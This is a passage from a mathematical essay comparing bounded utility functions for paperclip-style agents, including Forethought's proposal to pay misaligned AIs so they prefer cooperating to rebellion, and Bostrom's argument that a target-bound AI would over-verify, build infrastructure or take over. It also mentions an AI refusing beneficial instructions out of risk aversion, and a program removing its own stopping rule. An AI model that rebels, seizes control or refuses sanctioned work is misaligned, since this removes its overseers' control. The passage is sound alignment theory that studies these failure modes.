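As the hyperbolic agent gains paperclips, it will give up more of them for a long shot, but it needs better odds to bet everything. With 1,000 paperclips, it will give up 67 times as many for a 1 in 1,000 chance as it would with five, but it won't bet them all if its chance of winning is below 99%. These are consistent because the small bet leaves nearly all its paperclips safe.

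The agents can disagree even when the prize is modest. Suppose each has 90 paperclips and can stake them all on a gamble with a 5% risk of losing them. The hyperbolic agent accepts if winning would leave it with more than 180 paperclips. The exponential agent refuses whatever the prize, because it tolerates a risk of at most about 1 in 8,100, and the agent with the cut-off tolerates no risk.

### Outbidding a takeover

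Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) makes a proposal for AI safety that relies on these required probabilities. It recommends training AI systems to value money and computing power according to a function such as 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the system's wealth in dollars. Multiplied by 100, this is the exponential function with a ceiling of 100. The training is meant to make a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend, prefer a modest payment to trying to take over the world.

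In Forethought's main example, the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and will leave it with nothing if it fails. Its developers offer to pay it for cooperating, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance they will keep their word. It cooperates if 0.51 × u(payment) is more than half its utility ceiling, which requires a payment of about $394. The table shows how the required payment changes with the shape of the utility function and the AI's trust in the offer.

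| Chance that the developers pay | Cut-off | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $98 | $393 | $5,000 |
| 50.1% | $99.80 | $622 | $50,000 |
| 50.01% | $99.98 | $852 | $500,000 |

As the two probabilities get closer, the payment barely changes under the cut-off and rises slowly under the exponential function. Under the hyperbolic function, the payment grows tenfold with each row, because only a very large payment brings the AI's utility close enough to its ceiling.

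Forethought chose the exponential function partly because wealth doesn't change which bets an AI with that function prefers. If the AI already has $1,000 that it will keep whatever happens, the payment in the first row is still $393. A hyperbolic AI would now want $55,000. An AI with the cut-off would be indifferent between rebelling and cooperating, and no payment could change that. The exponential function therefore has an advantage when developers expect the AI to get richer and can't threaten what it has. If a failed rebellion would also cost the AI its savings, wealth makes all three kinds of AI more reluctant to rebel.

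A ceiling that is too low can also lead an AI to steal. Forethought describes an AI that can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. The AI in its main example cooperates, but a much more risk-averse one would steal. By the same calculation, the AI steals if its ceiling is below about $19 with the cut-off, $14 with the exponential function or $10 with the hyperbolic. Raising the ceiling to $1 million avoids this and makes the AI almost risk-neutral for bets of $1,000, but it also raises the payment needed to prevent a rebellion to $3.94 million.

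Current language models are far less cautious than Forethought's example, though *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that four frontier models became more risk-averse as the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million.

### Where each agent stops dealing with the devil

In the devil's deals, each new ticket multiplies the years of happy life by ten and cuts their probability by 0.1%. With a ceiling of a million years, the tickets have these expected utilities, as a share of the ceiling:

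| Deal | Years | Cut-off | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.0995 | 0.0947 | 0.0905 |
| 6 | 1 million | **0.9940** | 0.6283 | 0.4970 |
| 7 | 10 million | 0.9930 | **0.9930** | 0.9027 |
| 8 | 100 million | 0.9920 | 0.9920 | 0.9822 |
| 9 | 1 billion | 0.9910 | 0.9910 | **0.9900** |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.9900 | 0.9900 | 0.9899 |

The agent with the cut-off stops at deal 6, the exponential agent at deal 7 and the hyperbolic agent at deal 9. All three keep at least a 99% chance of collecting. An agent whose utility is the number of years never stops, because each deal multiplies its expected years by 9.99.

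The gaps between the agents are small here because a 0.1% risk is fairly large. If each deal lowered the probability by only one part in a million, the agent with the cut-off would stop at deal 6, the exponential agent at deal 8 and the hyperbolic agent at deal 12. At one part in a trillion, the hyperbolic agent would stop at deal 18 and the other two would stop where they did before. The hyperbolic agent goes one deal further each time the risk shrinks tenfold. The exponential agent doesn't go past deal 8 until the risk is below about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the agent with the cut-off never goes past deal 6.

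Raising the ceiling tenfold moves every stopping point by one deal. In the original game, a hyperbolic agent with a ceiling of a million years therefore stops at the same deal as an agent with a cut-off at a billion. An observer couldn't tell from that game alone which function an agent had, but could tell from the version with smaller risks, where the hyperbolic agent would continue as far as deal 12.

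### Vast gains refused for a little safety

These refusals are also the main reason to object to a ceiling. With a ceiling of 10, a hyperbolic agent ranks a 90% chance of 3↑↑↑3 units no higher than 90 units for certain, and the other two agents rank it lower. If the units are good lives, the agent gives up a 90% chance of an unimaginably large population to avoid a 10% chance of having none.

A related worry is that an AI might discover that the universe is much larger than anyone thought and decline to expand into it because it already has 99.999% of its highest possible utility. At that point, an agent with any of the three functions will accept at most a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing everything, however much it could gain. The cut-off function reaches 99.999% just below c, the exponential function at about 11.5c and the hyperbolic function at 99,999c. An agent whose function levels off more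 slowly reaches that point at a larger amount, but until then it gives up more for long shots.

Forethought accepts that choosing a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe looks unwise, but defends the preference as stable. The agent satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so the usual series of trades can't drain its money. Imagining many repetitions of a gamble also gives it no reason to accept one, because an exponential agent that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects them as a package. This answers the concern that an intelligent AI would reason its way out of such preferences, but it doesn't show that anyone should want an AI to apply them to human lives.

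### The step function's gambles

A ceiling on utility does not stop an agent from risking everything on a long shot if its current holdings have no utility. A program with eight paperclips and a utility function that steps up at nine will give up all eight for a one-in-a-million chance of nine, or even a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance, because the required probability, u(s)/c, is 0/1 = 0. With a ceiling of 9, an agent holding eight paperclips would need a probability of 0.89 under the cut-off min(x, 9), 0.59 under the exponential function and 0.47 under the hyperbolic.

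The program can accept long shots even without a sudden jump in utility. Suppose the utility of x paperclips is (x/9)^k up to nine paperclips and 1 beyond that. With k = 20, eight paperclips have a utility of about 0.095, so the program will stake them on a 10% chance of nine. With k = 100, it will stake them on a chance of 1 in 100,000. These functions curve upwards below the target, so most of their utility comes from the last few paperclips.

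Concavity rules this out. If a concave function starts at zero and reaches its ceiling at T paperclips, an agent with s paperclips already has at least s/T of the highest possible utility, so it won't stake them all on a chance of success lower than s/T. The function min(x, c) gives exactly this minimum because it is a straight line up to the ceiling. A designer who wants a program to fill an order of nine paperclips should therefore give it partial credit for eight.

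### Threats

A ceiling on utility doesn't limit losses, so an agent also needs a floor to resist threats. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that a paperclip-maximising AI might rewrite its utility function to make itself immune to a mugger who threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale.

Whether a new function would help depends on how it treats negative amounts, which can occur if, for example, x is the number of paperclips minus the number of some other object that the AI wants to avoid. The cut-off min(x, 9) has no lower limit, so a threat of −10³⁰ with a probability of 10⁻¹² lowers the AI's expected utility by 10¹⁸. The function x/(|x| + 1) stays between −1 and 1, so the same threat lowers expected utility by at most 2 × 10⁻¹².

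Of the three functions, the exponential is the most vulnerable to unlikely threats, because it falls exponentially below zero. Suppose each agent has a ceiling of 10, holds five paperclips, and gives a threat a probability of 10⁻¹². The agent with the cut-off hands over all five once the threatened outcome is worse than about −5 trillion. The exponential agent does so at −267, and a hyperbolic agent with the function 10x/(|x| + 10) never does.

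Forethought gives an example of an AI that wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. Its utility function is 1 − e^(−0.01s), where s is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red. The AI turns down a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. The red outcome has a utility of about −485 million, so even at that probability it lowers expected utility by about 4.85, while the blue paperclips can add at most 1.

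This doesn't always push the AI towards drastic action. Adding 394 blue paperclips to the disaster makes it about 51 times less bad. In another of Forethought's examples, the AI prefers cooperating to rebelling, even though rebelling leaves a 10% chance of the full disaster, while cooperating leaves a 9.8% chance of it and a 10.2% chance of a disaster softened by the AI's payment. Forethought still advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising human welfare. An AI with both might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because it slightly raised the risk of a terrible future.

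The formal case for a floor mirrors the case for a ceiling. Without a floor, a St Petersburg game with losses instead of prizes has an expected utility of minus infinity. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) cites a 1970 theorem by Kenneth Arrow that a utility function satisfying his conditions for expected utility must be bounded above and below.

But even a floor leaves an agent open to threats against what it already has. Suppose it can't have fewer than zero paperclips, it holds 1,000, and a mugger threatens to destroy them all. The agent gives the threat a probability of 10⁻¹², and its ceiling, if it has one, is 10. It pays a fee of f if u(1,000 − f) is greater than (1 − 10⁻¹²) × u(1,000), which gives these limits:

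| Utility function | Most the agent will pay |
|---|---|
| No ceiling, u(x) = x | 0.000000001 paperclips |
| Hyperbolic | 0.0000001 paperclips |
| Exponential | 724 paperclips |
| Cut-off | 990 paperclips |

For long shots, only the hyperbolic agent gave up more as it got richer. Here it gives up almost nothing, while the agent with the cut-off gives up all 990 of its spare paperclips to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk to the ten that count. A tie-breaking rule makes no difference, because the agent strictly prefers to give them up. The spare paperclips are worthless under the designer's own utility function, but they may be very useful to the mugger.

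*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* proposes logical decision theory, which takes into account how others predict an agent's choices, as a different defence against threats. It holds that agents following this theory receive fewer threats because they don't give in to them. This doesn't deter muggers who would carry out the mugging for its own sake, and bounded utility doesn't protect an agent with spare paperclips from them either.

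### Long shots that a ceiling encourages

Beckstead and Thomas argue that a ceiling can even make an agent favour a long shot that most people would ignore. In their example, everyone in Utopia has an excellent life. Historians have good evidence that past generations did too, but can't quite rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a horrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true. The long shot is a policy that would give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the records are false.

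An agent that values the total good in all of history may choose the second policy. If the records are true, the total is already close to the ceiling, so the benefits to everyone alive add almost no utility. If they are false, the total is much lower, and even a small benefit adds a noticeable amount. Beckstead and Thomas find this strange because it gives so much weight to an unlikely conspiracy, and because helping everyone alive seems important whatever happened in the past.

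The shape of an agent's utility function determines how likely the conspiracy must be for the agent to act on it. Suppose the ceiling is 10 and the total good is 1,000 if the records are true and 5 if they are false. The first policy adds 1 if the records are true, and the second adds 0.01 if they are false. An agent with no ceiling would choose the second policy only if it thought the records were at least 99% likely to be false. A hyperbolic agent would choose it if that probability were above about 2.2%, and an exponential agent if it were above about 6 × 10⁻⁴². An agent with the cut-off would choose it at any probability above zero.

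## Uncertain cut-offs and background amounts

An agent with a concave saturating function makes the same choices as an agent that has a cut-off but doesn't know where it is. Suppose a designer wants the paperclip program to stop valuing paperclips once an office has enough, and thinks the right cut-off is equally likely to be 5 or 15. The utility of x paperclips is then either min(x, 5) or min(x, 15), and the program can average the two. The first five paperclips add one unit each because they count either way. The next ten add half a unit each because they count only if the cut-off is 15, and any beyond those add nothing.

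The average has a ceiling of 10, the mean of 5 and 15, and it bends twice, while a function with a single cut-off bends once. With more possible cut-offs, the bends become smaller and closer together, until the average looks like a smooth curve.

### Saturating functions as averages

Let u be any concave function that starts at zero with a slope of 1 and has a ceiling. Because u is concave, its slope u′(t) never rises. The slope must also fall towards zero, or the utility would eventually pass the ceiling. A quantity that falls from 1 towards 0 without rising can serve as the probability that an uncertain number is greater than t, so we can define an uncertain cut-off K by P(K > t) = u′(t).

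The value of min(x, K) is the length of the part of the line from 0 to x that lies below K. To find its average, add up the probability that K lies beyond t for every point t between 0 and x:

E[min(x, K)] = ∫₀ˣ P(K > t) dt = ∫₀ˣ u′(t) dt = u(x)

As x grows, the left side approaches the mean of K and the right side approaches the ceiling, so the ceiling is the mean cut-off. The three functions with ceiling c therefore correspond to three beliefs about K that all have the same mean:

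- Under min(x, c), K is certain to be c.
- Under the exponential function, P(K > t) = e^(−t/c).
- Under the hyperbolic function, P(K > t) = 1/(1 + t/c)². For x/(x + 1), where the ceiling is 1, this is 1/(1 + t)².

The smooth cut-off function x − x²/(4c) arises in the same way, when K is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2c.

With a ceiling of 10, the probability that K is greater than a given number is:

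| Number of paperclips | Cut-off | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.0001 |

A function has a plateau if there is a largest possible cut-off, and keeps rising if there isn't. Even if a cut-off is certain to exist, the function can still be unbounded. For example, the natural logarithm of 1 + x has slope 1/(1 + x), which corresponds to a cut-off K that is always finite but has an infinite mean. The logarithm is unbounded because that mean is infinite.

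### Why the price of a long shot varies

An agent will give up about p times its headroom divided by its marginal utility for a long shot with probability p. If the agent already has x and the cut-off K is uncertain, its marginal utility is the probability that K is greater than x. Its headroom is the average amount by which K exceeds x, counting zero when it doesn't. Headroom divided by marginal utility is therefore the average distance from x to K in the cases where K is greater than x.

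If the agent knows its cut-off, the remaining distance to it shrinks with every paperclip. Under the exponential function, the expected distance is always c if the agent hasn't yet reached the cut-off, just as the expected wait for a radioactive atom to decay doesn't depend on how long the atom has already lasted. Under the hyperbolic function, the expected distance grows. If the ceiling is 10 and the agent has 90 paperclips, the probability that the cut-off K is greater than 90 is only 1%, but if it is, K is on average another 100 paperclips away. The hyperbolic agent gives up more for long shots as it gains paperclips because it still gives some weight to very distant cut-offs. A designer who chooses this function for its simple formula also assigns a 1 in 10,000 probability to the right cut-off being above 1,000, when the average is 10.

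### Two limits of the equivalence

An agent that is unsure of its cut-off can benefit from learning it, unlike an agent with a fixed utility function. Suppose the program whose cut-off is 5 or 15 must choose between five certain paperclips and a 50% chance of fifteen. Both options score 5. If it can first ask the designer which cut-off is right, it will take the five paperclips if the answer is 5, for a utility of 5, and gamble if the answer is 15, for an expected utility of 7.5. Asking therefore raises its expected utility to 6.25. The two agents are equivalent only while the uncertain one has no way to learn about K.

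The average also assumes that the first paperclip is worth the same whatever the cut-off is. A designer might instead think that reaching the cut-off is equally valuable wherever it lies, and average min(x, K)/K. High cut-offs then count for less. The certain five paperclips score 2/3 and the gamble scores 1/2, so they no longer tie. This average cannot exceed 1, even if K has an infinite mean. A probability distribution over cut-offs therefore determines a utility function only once the designer has decided how to compare utilities across them.

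### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

A second interpretation applies to any bounded increasing function, concave or not. Castagnoli and Li Calzi showed in *Expected Utility Without Utility* (1996) that an agent's expected utility can be read as the probability that its lottery does at least as well as an independent benchmark.

To see why, divide a utility function that starts at zero by its ceiling. The result rises from 0 towards 1, so it can serve as the probability that an uncertain target T is no higher than x. If a lottery yields x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, and T is independent of the lottery, then the probability of meeting the target is

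p₁P(T ≤ x₁) + p₂P(T ≤ x₂) + … = EU/c

A maximiser with a bounded utility function therefore always chooses the option most likely to meet the target. If it knows the target, its utility is a step function. An agent with the function min(x, 10) acts as if the target were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, so it gives partial credit for nine paperclips.

Under this interpretation, an agent will stake everything only if its probability of winning is at least u(x)/c, which is the probability that its current holdings already meet the target.

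Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest three interpretations of the target: what the agent could get by not taking part, a minimum acceptable level that it doesn't know exactly, or the prize that someone in its position could fairly expect. They don't find any of the three fully convincing. The second fits an artificial agent best, since its designer may well be unsure how much is enough. If the utility function is concave, low targets are more likely than high ones. Castagnoli and Li Calzi call such a target pessimistic and compare it to believing in Murphy's law.

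*Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) extended the result to agents that form their own probabilities. It proved that an observer can't tell from such an agent's choices whether it is maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target. Bordley and LiCalzi presented this as a link between maximising and satisficing. A satisficer takes the first option that meets its target, while their agent compares all the options and takes the one most likely to do so. They also thought people might find it easier to estimate roughly how likely various targets are than to assign utilities. *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty* (LiCalzi, 1998) used the same idea to explain why people often avoid risks when they stand to gain and seek them when they stand to lose. People would behave this way if the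 most likely target were close to what they already have.

The equivalence requires the target to be independent of the lottery. Suppose the office is equally likely to order 5 or 15 paperclips. One machine makes exactly the number ordered, while another makes 15 when the order is for 5 and 5 when it is for 15. The first always fills the order and the second does so half the time. But both make 5 or 15 paperclips with equal probability, so any utility function of the number of paperclips gives them the same expected utility. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) later treated ordinary expected utility as the special case in which the benchmark is independent of the agent's options.

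### When agents with every cut-off agree

Averaging cut-offs also gives a test for when all risk-averse agents agree. In economics, one lottery dominates another in the second order if its expected utility is at least as high under every increasing concave function. *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (2024) describes this order as one of the most fundamental tools for decisions under risk, and notes that actuaries use a mirror image of it for losses.

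If one lottery scores at least as high as another under the cut-off function min(x, t) for every t, it also does so under every concave saturating function with a finite initial slope, because each such function is, apart from rescaling, an average of cut-off functions. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) uses piecewise linear functions of this kind to restrict the rewards that a decision-maker may collect over a long series of choices.

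A certain 40 paperclips passes this test against a 50% chance of 70. When the cut-off is 40 or less, the gamble scores half as much as the certain option, and when the cut-off is higher, the gamble scores at most 35 against the certain option's 40. But neither of the program's two machines dominates the other. An agent prefers the old machine's certain 40 paperclips if its cut-off is below 80, and the new machine's 50% chance of 100 if its cut-off is above 80.

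This explains why the program's choice depended on its utility function when the ceiling was 100. The exponential function gives 55% of the weight to cut-offs below 80, and the hyperbolic function gives them 69%. The old machine's advantage reaches 20 at a cut-off of 40, while the new machine's advantage never exceeds 10. Both saturating agents therefore chose the old machine.

### Paperclips that exist anyway

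So far, the agent's choices have determined all of the quantity it values, but usually some of that quantity exists whatever the agent does. Beckstead and Thomas consider this a serious problem for any ceiling on the value of people's lives. If the universe already contains enough good lives to bring total utility close to the ceiling, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty adds almost no utility. They find it implausible that wonderful events in remote galaxies long ago could make these improvements trivial.

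Whether such events change an agent's choices depends on its utility function. Let b be the background amount and x the amount the agent adds. The added utility is u(b + x) − u(b), which works out as follows:

| Utility function | Utility added by x | Ceiling that would give the same choices without a background |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, b below c | min(x, c − b) | c − b |
| Cut-off, b at or above c | 0 | none, since the agent is indifferent |
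| Exponential | e^(−b/c) × c(1 − e^(−x/c)) | c |
| Hyperbolic | (c/(b + c))² × (b + c)x/(x + b + c) | b + c |

The factor in front of the multiplication sign doesn't depend on x, so it never affects a choice. If the background is at least c, an agent with the cut-off has no reason to prefer one option to another. The background doesn't affect the exponential agent's choices. The hyperbolic agent behaves as if the background had been added to its ceiling, so it is nearly risk-neutral when the stakes are small compared with the background.

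For example, suppose each agent has a ceiling of 10 and can either add ten paperclips for certain or take a 50% chance of adding thirty. With no background, all three choose the certain ten. The exponential agent makes the same choice with any background. The agent with the cut-off prefers the certain ten when the background is below 10 and is indifferent when it is 10 or more. The hyperbolic agent switches to the gamble when the background is above 20.

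A known background can therefore remove much of the protection that a hyperbolic function gives against long shots. Suppose Pascal values everyone's happy days with a hyperbolic function whose ceiling is 1,000. With no background, he refuses to give up one happy day for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ more. If he learns that other people have already had 10²⁰ happy days, he acts as if his ceiling were about 10²⁰ and accepts the gamble, because the expected gain is worth about 99 days.

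Adding a known background amount does not change how an exponential utility function ranks lotteries, which is a standard result in economics. Castagnoli and Li Calzi note that only linear and exponential functions make preferences between lotteries independent of initial wealth. A linear function has no ceiling, so among bounded functions only the exponential has this property. A larger background amount may make all further gains less valuable under other functions that approach a ceiling, but the gains shrink in the same proportion only if the function is exponential.

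This immunity covers only choices about one quantity. If the program also values staplers, with a separate utility that is added on, the factor e^(−b/c) affects its choices. With a background of 10c paperclips, each further paperclip is worth about 22,000 times less, relative to a stapler, than it would be with no background. So Beckstead and Thomas's worry about people in poverty remains if the agent has other uses for its resources that the ceiling doesn't affect.

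### Not knowing how close the ceiling is

An agent may also be unsure how large the background is. An altruist who values every happy life in history would need to know how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt to work out how much utility one more happy life adds. It seems strange for a decision about whom to help today to depend on archaeology.

For an agent with a cut-off, this uncertainty smooths out the corner in its utility function. If the background amount doesn't depend on what the agent does, then after the agent has made x paperclips, the marginal expected utility of making more is the probability that the background is below c − x, where c is the ceiling. This probability falls gradually as x grows, so the agent acts as if it had a concave utility function. If the ceiling is 10 and the background is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, making x paperclips adds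 x − x²/20 to expected utility, which levels off at ten paperclips.

The agent then chooses differently from one that knows the background is 5, even though 5 is the average. The better-informed agent prefers five certain paperclips to an 80% chance of ten, by 5 to 4. The less informed agent prefers the gamble, by 4 to 3.75, because the background may be low enough for the extra paperclips to count. Its expected utility still has a plateau, since no paperclip beyond the tenth can count if the background is at least zero. The cut-off would become a true saturating function only if there were no limit to how negative the background could be.

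Uncertainty also removes most of the indifference that a large background would cause. Suppose the agent's ceiling is 10, and it assigns a 99.9999% probability to a background of 1,000 and the remaining 0.0001% to a background of zero. If the background is 1,000, nothing the agent does matters, so it chooses exactly as it would if it were sure the background was zero. It becomes indifferent only if it is certain that the background is at least 10.

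A hyperbolic agent makes a similar shift. If it knows that the background is 990, it prefers a 50% chance of thirty more paperclips to ten more for certain. If it gives a 1% probability to there being no background, it prefers the certain ten, because their expected gain in utility is 0.051, compared with 0.039 for the gamble. Each paperclip adds so much more utility without a background that this 1% possibility outweighs the other 99%. The exponential agent doesn't need to know the background, provided that the background is independent of what the agent can do. Uncertainty only replaces the factor e^(−b/c) with its average, which is the same for every option.

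A designer could also set the ceiling far above any plausible background amount, so that neither the background nor uncertainty about it would matter much. But the agent would then again favor the long shots that the ceiling was meant to rule out.

### Three prospects and a distant galaxy

Beckstead and Thomas have a more precise version of their objection, in which the background is not independent of the agent's success. It compares three prospects, where p and q are the probabilities of two different events:

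| Prospect | Lives with probability p | Lives with probability q | Lives otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n | 0 | 0 |
| B | n | n | 0 |
| C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

Suppose q is a trillionth of p and N is a trillion times n. Any timid theory ranks B at least as high as C in some case of this kind, because no increase in the number of lives makes up for the slight fall in probability from p + q to p.

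Now suppose that the n lives in the first column are in another galaxy, where the agent can't affect them. If the agent does nothing, the result is A. Choosing B gives it a probability q of creating n lives, and choosing C gives it a probability p of creating N. The agent therefore ranks a tiny chance of creating some lives at least as high as a trillion times greater chance of creating a trillion times as many.

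The utility function determines how many lives the other galaxy must have before this happens. The agent ranks B at least as high as C when q × u(n) is at least p × (u(n + N) − u(n)). With a ceiling of 10 billion, this requires n to be at least about 10 billion under the cut-off, 276 billion under the exponential function and 10²² under the hyperbolic function. The exponential agent reaches this point at a much smaller n than the hyperbolic agent, even though a known background never changes the exponential agent's choices.

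This is because the agent's success under C depends on the same event as the lives in the other galaxy. Under C, the agent creates N lives only if that galaxy is already full of life, whereas under B it creates n lives only if the galaxy would otherwise be empty. If the background were certain, or independent of the agent's success, every saturating agent would prefer the greater chance of creating more lives, and an agent with a cut-off would at worst be indifferent.

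An agent might reasonably care about whether there is any life at all, and B raises that probability from p to p + q. But when q is a trillionth of p, this is a very small increase for the number of lives given up, and the conclusion still seems hard to accept. Background and success could also be linked in practice. If the laws of nature are unusually favourable to life, other galaxies probably contain more of it, and an attempt to create more here is also more likely to succeed.

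### Counting only what the agent changes

One reply is that the agent should value only the difference it makes. Its utility would then be u(x), where x is the amount it adds, so lives in other galaxies would not affect the calculation. In the example above, every agent would choose C. A related proposal is to ignore everything outside the agent's causal future, meaning the part of the universe its actions could still affect.

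Beckstead and Thomas reply that the best kinds of lives don't matter less because they are far away. They add that it is just as strange for an agent's choices to depend so heavily on nearby lives it can't affect. They also cite objections by Greaves and colleagues to valuing only the difference one makes, and think these objections apply to all timid theories.

A simple case shows what can go wrong. A fair coin determines whether there are 20 good lives elsewhere (heads) or none (tails). The first option adds 8 lives either way, for a total of 28 or 8. The second adds nothing on heads and 29 on tails, for a total of 20 or 29. The second option's worse total is higher than the first option's worse total, and its better total is higher too. With a ceiling of 10, the agents score the options as follows:

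| Utility function | Lives added, first option | Lives added, second option | Total lives, first option | Total lives, second option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 8 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Exponential | 5.51 | 4.72 | 7.45 | 9.05 |
| Hyperbolic | 4.44 | 3.72 | 5.91 | 7.05 |

Every agent that counts only the lives it adds chooses the first option, because that option is certain to make a difference, while every agent that counts all lives chooses the second. An agent that cares about people should care how many good lives there are, not whether it created them, so this is a serious objection to the reply when the quantity is lives.

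This objection is weaker when the agent has a limited job. A program that must make ten paperclips for an office doesn't need to count the paperclips in other offices, and counting only its own output is a natural way to describe the task. But the designer still has to decide whether the count covers everything the program has ever made or restarts with each decision. If it covers everything, the program's earlier output becomes a background amount, with all the effects described above. If it restarts every day, a program with a cut-off at ten has a reason to make ten paperclips a day for as long as it runs. Copies cause the same problem, because a thousand programs that each count only their own output have a reason to make 10,000 paperclips between them.

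## Tiny doubts about having reached the goal

An agent that maximises min(x, 9) gains nothing from a tenth paperclip if it has nine, but it can never be completely sure that it has nine. One may be badly bent, or the agent may have miscounted. The agent can then raise its expected utility only by reducing the small probability that it has fallen short, and it will do so however small that probability is, if acting has no downside.

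### Making spares

Suppose the goal is nine sound paperclips, and each one the program makes has a 0.9 probability of being sound, independently of the others. Making only nine will probably not be enough, so the program makes spares.

| Paperclips made | Chance of at least nine sound | Expected utility under min(x, 9) | Utility added by the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.39 | 8.10 | 0.90 |
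| 10 | 0.74 | 8.65 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.97 | 8.97 | 0.081 |
| 15 | 0.9997 | 8.9997 | 0.0013 |
| 20 | 0.99999994 | 8.99999994 | 0.0000003 |

A spare paperclip adds utility only if it is sound and the program would otherwise be short of its goal, so its value is 0.9 times the current chance of being short. That chance soon falls about fivefold with each new spare but never reaches zero, so a program with nothing else in its utility function keeps making paperclips for as long as it can.

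This changes if the designer penalizes effort by subtracting a small, fixed amount of utility for every paperclip made. The table shows how many paperclips each agent then makes if its ceiling is 9.

| Cost per paperclip | Cut-off | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13 | 45 | 85 |
| 0.001 | 15 | 68 | 290 |
| 0.000001 | 19 | 138 | about 9,500 |

With the cut-off, a cost ten thousand times smaller leads to only six more paperclips. The saturating agents make many more when the cost falls, but mostly because their utility still rises with the number of paperclips. If every paperclip were certain to be sound, the three agents would make 9, 62 and 276 at a cost of 0.001, so doubt accounts for 6, 6 and 14 of their totals.

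### Counting and recounting

An agent that doubts it has reached its goal can check as well as make spares. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, for example, Armstrong describes a bounded agent obsessively counting its paperclips.

Nick Bostrom explained why an agent would do this in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that a programmer could not make a paperclip AI safe just by giving it a target, such as a million paperclips, after which it should stop. He said a reasonable AI would never give exactly zero probability to having failed, so counting the paperclips again would have a higher expected utility than stopping. He allowed for exceptions if the AI has a special kind of motivation, or if its goal also penalises plans that affect too much of the world.

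*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives a version of the argument with a target of ten paperclips. Even with a target this modest, an AI might build enormous factories or computers to make sure it had met it. The guide presents this as a case of "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense.

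Bostrom's argument is correct for an agent that values nothing except meeting its target, but counting is useful only if the result might change what the agent does. If the program finds that one of its nine paperclips is bent, it can make another, but if it has run out of wire, it can't replace a bent one and has no reason to count.

When the program can replace faulty paperclips, checking them may also take fewer resources than making extras. With a perfect test, it needs to make ten paperclips on average to get nine sound ones, compared with fifteen to be 99.97% sure of nine without a test. Recounting ten paperclips also requires little infrastructure. An agent would build a vast inspection plant only if the plant removed some doubt that a simpler check would leave, or if building it did not lower the agent's utility.

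A commenter on Armstrong's post preferred agents that maximise until they meet some criterion and then stop. For example, a program might switch itself off once it was 99.9% sure of having nine paperclips. This stopping rule limits the program's own recounting, but doesn't stop any machines the program has already set to work. The program also has a reason to remove the rule if it is separate from the utility function.

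Ignoring small probabilities would also let the program stop. Under tail discounting with a threshold of 1 in 1,000, it would treat fifteen paperclips as certain to include nine sound ones. But the tie-breaking rule would still lead it to make a sixteenth if doing so had no downside.

### Doubts that more paperclips can't remove

Spares work well in the example because each paperclip fails independently. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that all the wire is brittle and no paperclip made from it is sound. The chance of having nine sound ones is now about 0.9987 with fifteen paperclips, and no number of paperclips raises it above 0.999.

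The program should then try something different. After fifteen paperclips, a sixteenth made from the same wire adds about 0.00028 to expected utility, while one made from another supplier's wire adds about 0.0012. This holds even if the other wire is just as likely to be brittle, because the two suppliers are unlikely to fail together. Similarly, recounting with a faulty sensor will repeat the mistake, but checking with a different instrument may reveal it.

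The program can't reduce some doubts. For example, it might be running in a simulation where none of its paperclips are real. If nothing it does can change that probability, the possibility lowers the expected utility of every option in the same proportion and doesn't affect its choice. The program's behaviour therefore depends on how much doubt each action would remove and what the program would give up by taking it.

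The wording of the goal also matters. If a program must have nine paperclips at noon today, only the risks over the next few hours matter. If the paperclips must still exist in a hundred years, someone may throw them away before then. At a risk of 1% a year, they have only about a 37% chance of surviving, so the doubt is no longer tiny. The program then has a strong reason to guard the paperclips or to control the people who might take them.

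### When a drastic plan is more reliable

A drastic plan, such as taking over the world to protect nine paperclips, appeals to an agent with a cut-off only if it makes success more likely. Suppose a modest plan leaves a residual doubt r, so it succeeds with probability 1 − r. A drastic plan succeeds with probability q, and failure under either plan is worth nothing. The agent prefers the drastic plan if

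q > 1 − r

It doesn't matter how many paperclips the drastic plan would produce, because any number above nine has the same utility. A saturating agent may accept a less reliable plan because it also values the larger quantity. With a ceiling of 9, the chances of success needed for a takeover that yields an enormous number of paperclips are as follows, if the modest plan has a 99.9% chance of success:

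| Paperclips from the modest plan | Cut-off | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.631 | 0.4995 |
| 90 | 0.999 | 0.99895 | 0.908 |
| 900 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.989 |

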